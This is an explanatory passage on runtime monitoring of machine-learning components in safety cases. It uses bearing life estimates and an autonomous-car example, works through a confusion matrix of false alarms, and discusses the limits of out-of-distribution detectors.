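A monitor could raise an alarm if the bearing's estimated remaining life jumps from 120 to 180 hours without a replacement. In the Tempe car, a monitor could have flagged the repeated label changes while there was still time to brake. The warning would have helped only if the car had slowed down, so the safety case must cover the response as well as the monitor.

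Monitors make errors of their own. Suppose a model fails on 100 of 100,000 inputs. A monitor catches 90% of the failures and raises a false alarm on 1% of the correct outputs:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Model wrong | 90 | 10 |
| Model right | 999 | 98,901 |

The monitor reduces undetected failures from 100 to 10, but only about 8% of its alarms are real. If the car brakes hard at every alarm, the false alarms may create a new hazard, and a driver who has to take over each time may start to ignore them.

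A monitor that detects unfamiliar inputs can also miss errors on familiar-looking ones, such as a clear stop sign that the model mislabels with high confidence. Even unrecognisable images may pass, as many did in Riccio and Tonella's tests of autoencoder checks. Engineers therefore have to test a monitor on the failures they expect it to catch, including failures they did not use to set its alarm threshold.

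Monitoring also provides data that no test before deployment can supply, such as how often fog occurs, how noisy the sensors are and whether performance is getting worse. Engineers can use these data to correct the assumptions in the safety case. However, monitoring does not always reveal whether the model's output was correct. If staff replace every bearing when its estimated remaining life falls below 100 hours, they will rarely learn how long those bearings would have lasted. Engineers would need to inspect the removed bearings, or run some of them to the end of their life on a test rig, to check the estimates.
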